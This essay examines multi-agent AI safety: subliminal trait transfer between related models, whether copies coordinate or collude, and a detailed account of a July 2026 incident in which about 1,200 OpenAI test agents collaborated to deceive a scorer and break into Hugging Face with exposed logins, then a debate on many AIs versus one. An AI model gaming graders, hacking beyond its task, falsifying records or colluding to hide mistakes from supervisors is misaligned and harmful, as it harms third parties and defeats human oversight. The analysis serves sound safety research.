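A model may pass a preference to another model with the same origin through text that doesn't mention that preference. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

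Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had started from different weights, so the numbers seem to have carried small traces of the first model's weights rather than a hidden message that any model could learn. Those traces can push another model in the same direction only if it started from nearly the same weights.

A developer that trains new models on the output of an older, related model could therefore pass on a fault that inspecting the text would not reveal. The experiment does not show that copies influence one another this way in ordinary use, because reading another copy's output does not change a model's weights. It also tested simple traits and relied on deliberate training on one model's output.

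### Would copies look after one another?

Goedecke, who traced the single machine of fiction to the mainframe, argued in 2026 that advanced AI will consist of many minds because of how the hardware works. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chips can read 5,000 gigabytes a second. One conversation can then get at most 50 tokens a second. But the chips can use each reading for many conversations at once, so a hundred conversations might each get nearly 50 tokens a second. Hardware limits how large a model can be, but running many copies of that model takes little extra hardware.

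Goedecke argues that if there are many minds, they will face the same conflicts of interest as people. Each may do what is best for its own task even when all would be better off cooperating, as with the agents that emptied the lake. He sees only two ways to avoid this: either there is just one powerful AI, or the copies share an identity so completely that they can't imagine having separate goals. He thinks developers are heading towards neither. They train agents to do well in individual conversations, and when copies work together, one usually gives the others orders. He notes that when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked another company, one of them justified helping another by saying that it might benefit its own task.

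The lake experiments support him in one respect, because they show that copies with the same weights can have different goals. The agents that used up the fish were copies of one model, and so were the selfish newcomer and the group it disrupted.

But copies may not need a shared identity to cooperate. Suppose two copies work for different customers and both need the same scarce computing time. If they share it, each gains 3. If both grab it, each gains 1. If only one grabs it, that copy gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each copy gains more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so if both follow ordinary self-interest, they end up with 1 each.

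A copy might reason differently if it knows that the other has the same weights. Let p be the chance that both make the same choice, whichever it is. Sharing brings 3p on average, and grabbing brings p + 5(1 − p), so sharing is better when p is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. *The Pando Problem* suggests that similar AIs could coordinate in this way without exchanging a message, because each treats its own decision as evidence of what the others will do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

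This reasoning could help copies avoid overfishing a lake, but it could also help them hide one another's mistakes from a human supervisor. Kulveit compares setting copies against each other to fencing one hand against the other with toothpicks, where a real fight is hard to have and much easier to fake.

But similarity alone is not enough for cooperation. Copies that all grab are also making the same choice, which is roughly what happened at the lake. To cooperate, they have to notice the similarity and reason from it, and different instructions may make their choices less alike. Goedecke's two solutions also omit the ordinary methods people use, such as a common employer or enforced rules. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents worked on one problem because the company assigned it to them, regardless of how they saw themselves.

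Goedecke expects that if a developer managed to give all copies of a model one identity, this would create a new weakness. An attacker could pose as another copy and tell an agent what it supposedly already believes. An agent that mistook the message for its own thought would have little reason to check it.

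## What did about 1,200 agents do in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent, and nobody had told the agents to work together. Nearly all were copies of one model, so the incident was an unplanned test of whether such copies behave like one mind.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They examined the agents' messages and their written reasoning about what to do next.

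From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, which would make the task impossible for many agents.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used and left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That is about 58 per agent, compared with 270 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, where the company had set the agents to work together.

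The agents were trying to get a passing score. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Some came to think that Hugging Face might hold useful information about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all.

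As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents had spent days trying to deceive a reader that did not exist. They got the idea from a paper about ExploitGym and passed it on to newcomers. Another copy was unlikely to correct the mistake, because it would probably have read the paper the same way.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, and the investigators could not establish why. The attack's main coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests a week later.

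### One model or a collective?

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but with fewer safeguards than the public version.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as Wijk and colleagues' account, attributes the incident primarily to one research model. But the company's longer technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement was also ambiguous about whether one model or many agents were responsible.

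The two investigations also differ in how they count the attackers. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of the research model. Wijk and colleagues credit two agents with the main breakthroughs. Agent 38148c found a way to read Hugging Face's files, and agent JAN183411 was the first to run commands on its servers. Other agents reproduced and extended their work.

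OpenAI's report adds history that the outside investigators did not cover. It starts with an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May. Agents began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, when one asked for a file it could not reach during a training run. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes a talk that OpenAI staff gave in early August and dates the origins to 7 May.

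OpenAI was training the research model while these notes were circulating, which matters more than the exact day. The company also says it trained the model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Its copies may have been quick to find one another in July because training had rewarded something similar.

### Names, jobs and rules

The agent that left the first note on the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task found the board and chose a slightly different name so that the others could tell them apart. The newcomer had much more left of its budget, the amount of work it could do before its run ended. The two treated each other as colleagues. PHASEONE10841 sent the newcomer a file of notes, and the newcomer thanked it and took over much of its work.

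The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. But it never controlled the whole group. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became active. During the attack, JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among the agents that gave out assignments.

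Some agents with the same task teamed up with what they called their "exact duplicates". Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks joined larger projects. They began naming owners for shared files and posting HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid spoiling one another's work.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a file that agent B owned disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to use it because only B was supposed to change that file. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

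At other times the rules were a formality. One agent proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD and concluded that the culprit was either reckless or malicious.

Agents were also often unaware of what others had done. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent apparently reinvented the mailbox, and this time the idea spread. PHASEONE10841 thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and did not fully realise that its own note had prompted them.

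Technical faults sometimes set an agent back to an earlier state, which erased its recent memory but left its messages on the board. After one such reset, an agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

### Why they helped one another

Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. One agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

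| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared logins or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

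Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, but the agents may have been less selfish than this suggests. Information about the scorer would have been useful to every agent with an impossible task, so an agent could help itself and the group at once. Telling these motives apart requires looking at cases where an agent helped others without gaining anything or while putting its own task at risk.

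Such help was common. Agents usually shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. An agent that cared only about its own score could have waited for others to find a way past the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind.

Some agents went further and accepted that their own run would probably fail. Certain experiments could reveal how the scoring system worked but were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them. Other agents looked for volunteers, especially among those with little budget left. One told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

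Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would reject them anyway for something already in their records. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent can reach that conclusion with very little concern for others.

Other agents were more reluctant. One, called KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to honour the promise. The investigators could not confirm that it kept the promise.

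An agent called 49903 proposed a type of experiment that other agents then tried at their own risk. When its own run was about to end, it prepared a more ambitious version, but estimated that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit and deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

A simpler explanation for much of the helpfulness may be that agents took requests on the board as instructions. "We should obey collective," KAM1196A wrote. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, an agent that did what a stranger on the board asked was doing roughly what its developer had rewarded, but on behalf of the wrong party.

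### Refusals, vetoes and impostors

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking.

A few agents held back. One saw another agent uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided not to take part. War on the Rocks also mentions refusals, including one by an agent that objected to "clearly infrastructure hacking". Another agent kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it considered that a serious ethical risk.

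In one case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent. 38148c, the agent that had found the stolen logins and the way into Hugging Face's files, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed the veto, although both were still part of a group that was breaking into a company.

No agent tried to warn a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it.

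On 13 July, agents began raising concerns about impostors. One said it had posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action it had not intended. Another pointed out that anybody could post under any name and might do so maliciously. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that they came from the same sender as earlier ones. At least 19 agents published keys for verifying their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day. Not every agent adopted the practice, and one acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

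Most of these agents had the same weights, but some requested proof of who was speaking, so those agents did not have the blind trust in other copies that Goedecke feared.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period starting on 7 July. The earlier notes from May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were outside the agreed scope.

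OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI did not pay them, but they accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

War on the Rocks objects that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period and supplied the data. But after the investigators said that the transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, OpenAI gave them a set that covered more than 90 per cent.

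People read only a small part of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have overstated how well the agents coordinated, and they cannot rule out that it deceived them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

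The transcripts come only from agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 per cent of them. The others may have solved their tasks, failed to find the board, or seen it and ignored it. The incident therefore can't establish how often copies of the model would join such a group if they had the chance.

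### Skynet, a hive, a tribe or individuals

In July, before anyone had published a count of the agents, an Associated Press article on WTOP's website reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July 2026. The article described a "rogue artificial intelligence system" that had broken into another company "on its own", but added that the Skynet of the films had not arrived. After the August reports, Shivam (2026) wrote in Business Standard that the truth was considerably more complicated than one model getting out of a test.

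The attack resembled Skynet's in that no human ordered it and one model was behind most of it. Unlike Skynet's attack, it involved agents that vetoed one another or broke a promise. Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test, and some gave up their own runs to help others pass.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compared AI swarms to bees in comments to CBS News. He said that bees work for the benefit of the hive and that a colony may be better viewed as "one single mind". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective".

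The hive comparison fits the sacrifices well, and also how quickly newcomers fitted in. Agents also understood notes too short to mean much to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the writer and the reader were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

But the agents did not share one memory. They invented the same thing twice and overwrote one another's files, and some demanded signatures from agents that were almost certainly copies of themselves. Agent 49903 put its own score ahead of the group's research. The agents were more like Ann Leckie's ancillaries after their signals are blocked than like Skynet.

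Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours. A tribe has shared norms, sacrifices for the group, and institutions that outlast its members. Morris finds all three in the incident. The HOLD rule, the pressure to keep promises, the signed messages and PHASEONE10841's handover to its successor fit his description well.

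Morris's claim that this behaviour emerged spontaneously is weaker. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and the model had presumably also learned from a lot of human writing about how teams work. An agent that announces a countdown before it changes a shared file may be imitating a software engineer rather than reinventing human culture. The investigators also found that when agents falsified records, they were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom thought about human readers, whereas Morris says they did it to look good to future judges, as human communities do.

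Goedecke regards the agents as individuals with their own interests. The table of motives supports him, since 97 of the 100 agents wanted something that would improve their own chances. His view also explains why recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. It explains less well why agents rarely traded and didn't free-ride. Several agents wrote that they would be gone before their experiment produced a result and that they were doing it for the others.

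War on the Rocks cautions against attributing loyalty or a fear of death to the agents based on such remarks. Their actions are better established than their motives. Most of them contributed to a common effort, and some stopped when they stood to lose a lot by continuing, as people in most organisations also do.

Cooperation was also unusually easy for the agents, because a trick that deceived the scorer would have worked for all of them, and using it would have taken nothing from the others. On the simulated lake, by contrast, every tonne one agent caught was unavailable to the rest. If OpenAI had announced that only the best hundred agents would pass, 38148c might not have shared the logins.

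## Would many AIs be safer than one?

No agent in the Hugging Face attack warned a human, so having many AIs does not guarantee that they will police one another. But nearly all of those agents were copies of one model, and all of them were trying to pass the same test. People who would rather have many AIs than one usually mean AIs that differ from one another and have something to gain by exposing each other's mistakes. If they are right, stories like *The Terminator*, in which Skynet has no rival that could stop it, leave out a source of hope as well as several dangers.

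### The case for rivals

The science fiction novelist David Brin has made this argument for years. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he complains that people who worry about AI ignore both science fiction's many thought experiments on the subject and the last 200 years of history. Societies have had some success restraining kings, priests and demagogues by making powerful people compete under fair rules, in markets, elections, science and the courts. Brin wants diverse AIs to hold each other accountable in the same way.

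A court shows why this might work even when the AIs are cleverer than the people they serve. Few jurors could find a mistake in a forensic test by themselves, but they can often follow the other side's expert when she points it out. AI researchers have proposed a similar method called debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on the case for many AIs, commented that debate is more convincing if the two AIs have unrelated designs, because they are then less likely to be colluding.

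Brin thinks an AI could easily split itself into separate units, but that it would be harder to keep them separate enough to compete sincerely. He also thinks any competitive system soon collapses unless somebody makes and enforces its rules.

The second advantage of having many AIs is that people can learn from failures. If the first powerful AI takes control of the world, its developer has one chance to get its goals right. If it is one of many, people can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had persuaded it to explain how to build a bomb. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) cites this as a sign that developers were losing control of their models. But everyone survived the mistake, and OpenAI could work on it. Learning this way depends on somebody noticing the failure, and new models can inherit faults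 from old ones.

Other AIs might also restrain one that goes wrong. Napoleon defeated most of the countries of Europe one at a time, but lost when enough of them fought him together. Likewise, an AI somewhat more capable than each of its rivals might be unable to defeat all of them at once, and the rivals would have a reason to work together against it before it grew stronger.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds several dangers of putting one organisation in charge of the most powerful AI. Ruthless people would compete to run it, and criminals and foreign governments would concentrate their attacks on it. Its staff would probably test the AI less thoroughly than a whole industry and its customers could. Rival states with nuclear weapons might strike before the project was finished if they believed it would give its owner control over them.

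Some of these benefits don't require many owners. The essay describes seL4, a small core for operating systems that gives each part of a computer system access only to what it needs. An attacker who breaks into one part can't automatically reach the rest. Vehicles that used seL4 withstood hackers in a test for the American military. A single developer could separate its AIs in the same way, though it would still be the only one deciding what to build.

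### What competition wears away

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known case against a world of competing powers, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that makes people give up things they care about. In what he calls a multipolar trap, anyone who gives up one of these things to compete better gets ahead, and the others have to do the same or lose.

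Suppose two groups of AIs run businesses, start with equal wealth, and each year earn as much as they own. The first group reinvests everything, so its wealth doubles each year. The second gives 5 per cent of its earnings to people who can offer nothing in return, so its wealth grows by 95 per cent. After 27 years, the first group is about twice as rich as the second. If the AIs earned that much every month instead, the same gap would develop in a little over two years.

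The generous group would still be far richer than when it started, so people might not mind that its share had shrunk. But they would object if both groups needed the same fixed supply of land or electricity, or if the other group used its wealth to take over the generous one.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls Alexander too pessimistic and argues that niceness can win if, for example, behaviour is 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. In the example above, 95 per cent selfishness still loses ground to 100 per cent, but only because generosity brings no return. An AI with a reputation for fairness might attract more customers and partners, and its generosity would then bring a return. The values most at risk are therefore those that no customer or partner will pay for.

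Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, gives a more general version of the argument. Hendrycks points out that natural selection does not need genes or even living things. It needs three conditions:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds spread faster than others.

AIs already meet all three conditions. Developers offer different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that few people use. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the options the first has and some extra ones. If the extra options are profitable, competitors will copy it, so dishonest AIs can become common even if nobody wants them.

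Hendrycks agrees that variety protects a population, just as a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease. But variety also speeds up selection by giving it more to choose from, which is a problem for people who want diverse AIs as a safeguard. He even tells an optimistic story in which one trustworthy company, OpenMind, supplies nearly all advanced AI and makes it safe for everyone, though he considers this highly improbable.

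The comparison with nature has limits, because people choose which AIs to train and buy. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection among lions. Dog breeders have produced gentle animals, but also some that can hardly breathe because buyers liked flat faces. Selection by customers can therefore favour good behaviour if customers can recognise it. Hendrycks worries that they will often reward an AI that only appears useful. He compares this with Volkswagen's cars, which limited their emissions during official tests but not on the road.

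### Would AIs side with people?

Even AIs that compete with one another might unite against people. Hendrycks considers several reasons why animals and humans cooperate and finds that most would favour AIs cooperating with each other rather than with people. One reason to cooperate is the prospect of being helped in return. Two equally capable AIs could help each other for years, but people may eventually have little to offer them, and Hendrycks makes the comparison that humans seldom cooperate with ravens.

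Another reason is that AIs might help one another as relatives do. Evolution can favour an animal that helps its relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. AIs resemble one another far more than they resemble humans, so Hendrycks expects any such tendency to work against people. He also grants that a jury is often wiser than one expert, but says this would not be true of a jury of adults and toddlers. In the same way, groups made up only of AIs might do better than groups that include humans as well.

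None of this means that AIs will form one camp. Humans are more closely related to one another than to horses, yet cavalrymen fought beside horses against other humans. Likewise, if a bank trains an AI to catch fraud, its similarity to other AIs gives it no obvious reason to abandon that job. The kinship argument also assumes that AIs spread more widely by helping one another, which will not happen as long as people decide which models to run.

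People may also keep some influence after AIs overtake them. The reader who commented on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that if two nearly equal AIs were in conflict, human help could decide which one won, even if humans couldn't defeat either AI on their own. Both AIs would then have a reason to offer people something for their help. The AIs could end this influence by making peace.

### One authority, one chance

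In the example of the generous AIs, a tax would solve the problem, because none would fall behind if every AI had to give up 5 per cent. But somebody would have to collect the tax from all of them, including those that would rather leave for a country without one. According to a published summary of his essay, Alexander doubts that an authoritarian state could escape the trap, because it would have to compete with foreign societies that accepted no such limits. He puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, which is in effect a benevolent singleton that protects human values from competition.

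Bostrom took singletons seriously for a similar reason. He thought they all share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Besides ending arms races, a singleton could change which traits help an AI to prosper, so that honest AIs did better than deceitful ones. It might also prevent extreme inequality. If people set up a singleton by agreement before anyone had a decisive lead, it could share the benefits of AI more fairly than a company or state that had seized power.

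But a single authority can still pursue conflicting goals. Hendrycks cites the American government, which in 2010 ran one campaign to get people to eat more cheese and another to get them to eat less saturated fat. A singleton that worked through millions of agents would have to divide its goals among them, and those agents could also end up working against each other.

A singleton could also make a mistake permanent. "All the eggs are in one basket," Bostrom writes. If one country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can see that others are doing better and demand a change. People under a bad singleton would have no such comparison. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton prevent any challenge from within, perhaps forever. This applies to well-meant mistakes as much as to tyranny. If a singleton had formed in 1800 and made its founders' moral views permanent,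 slavery might still be legal.

Bostrom's partial remedy is for a good singleton to deliberately maintain different societies within it. Brin favors competing AIs but can accept an "overmind" above them, as in his novel *Earth*, if it interferes as little as possible. Both therefore want variety under some common rules, and they disagree mainly about how much power the rule-maker needs. It needs enough to stop a multipolar trap, but a rule-maker strong enough to stop every trap may be too strong for anyone to correct.

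### Ten models or ten copies

Suppose one training run in five (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one) produces a model that will eventually turn on its users. Suppose also that a country relies on ten AIs to run its power grid, hospitals, banks and other services, and one day the first of them turns on its users.

If the ten AIs came from ten training runs with nothing in common, people have no new reason to distrust the other nine. On average about seven of the nine will be sound, and there is a 98 per cent chance that at least five are. The country can hand the first AI's work to another and use the rest to find out what the first one has done.

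If all ten AIs are copies of one model and the fault that made one misbehave is in the weights, the other nine have it too. They may be behaving well only because they haven't yet met the situation that triggered it. If the cause was something in the faulty copy's context, such as a malicious instruction, the others may be fine, but investigators will need time to find out. Until then, the only safe choice is to switch off all ten, including those that run the grid and the hospitals.

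Real training runs are somewhere in between, because developers use similar data and methods. Suppose half the risk comes from a flaw in some method that all ten developers use. When the first AI fails, there is an even chance that the other nine have the same flaw.

Whether ten separate models are safer also depends on how many must turn on their users to cause a disaster. The table gives the chance of a disaster, again assuming that one training run in five goes wrong and that separate runs are fully independent.

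| Rogue AIs needed for a disaster | Ten copies of one model | Ten separate models |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 89% |
| Three | 20% | 32% |
| Four | 20% | 12% |
| Five | 20% | 3% |

If a single rogue AI is enough to cause a disaster, ten separate models are more than four times as dangerous as ten copies of one model, because there are ten chances for a model to go rogue. If the other AIs can contain up to three rogues, the separate models are safer. Brin and Hendrycks could therefore agree on every fact about how AIs are trained and still disagree about safety if they had different views of how much damage one rogue can do.

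### What the answer depends on

The table depends on the AIs being independent of one another, and the evidence for that is mixed. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, a few of the agents ran on a different model from the rest but still took part. However, both models came from OpenAI. Agreement on exam questions is also a poor guide to loyalty, since an AI could make the same mistakes as a rival and still report it for theft.

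Sound AIs also need to be nearly as capable as the rogue. The top models on Epoch AI's index have similar scores, which is encouraging. But such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Gaps in capability could also widen quickly if AI begins to speed up its own development. And developers who are nearly tied have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

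Defence has to keep pace with attack, and whether it can probably differs from one field to another. In computing, a defender can repair a flaw everywhere within days of finding it, but in biology, an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. Hugging Face shut out its attackers within days, but this is weak evidence that defenders can cope with a large group of rogue agents, because many of the attackers had already stopped and they were not trying to do damage.

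Finally, people have to be able to enforce rules, as both Brin and Bostrom would expect. So far the rules are mostly promises. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays that year without a law to compel them. One year is too short to show whether governments will do more, and doing more may become harder if they come to depend on AI for their own work.

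These conditions can also conflict. Strict limits on who may train powerful models would make rules easier to enforce, but they would leave fewer independent developers. Publishing the weights of the best models would keep rivals close in ability, but it would also give every attacker a copy. Good security that stops a dangerous AI from disabling its rivals would also stop a safe AI from disabling a dangerous one.

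### A few companies with millions of copies

A few companies make the leading AI models, and each runs many copies. The industry therefore fits neither side of the comparison in most of this debate, which is between one AI and a large, varied population. One of Brin's readers similarly observes that the competitors in a free market are mostly businesses with strict internal hierarchies.

Suppose that three developers each run a million copies of their own model. The three million agents share only three sets of weights, any of which could be faulty. If one training run in five goes wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three models is faulty is 49 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is 10 per cent. With a single developer, the chance of a faulty model is 20 per cent, so three developers are safer than one if a disaster requires two faulty models,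 but more than twice as dangerous if it requires only one.

If one model is faulty, a million agents running on it may fail in the same way, and they may already be working inside banks, hospitals and the other two developers' customers. The sound AIs would then face something closer to a civil war than a lone criminal. Three companies also lack a singleton's power to settle disputes, so they can still race one another and cut back on safety.

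One practical advantage of this arrangement is that if a company finds a fault in its model, it can switch off or replace every copy it runs. No one could do that with three million agents that had three million owners. But the company has to notice the fault first and be willing to cut off its own customers while its two rivals keep operating.
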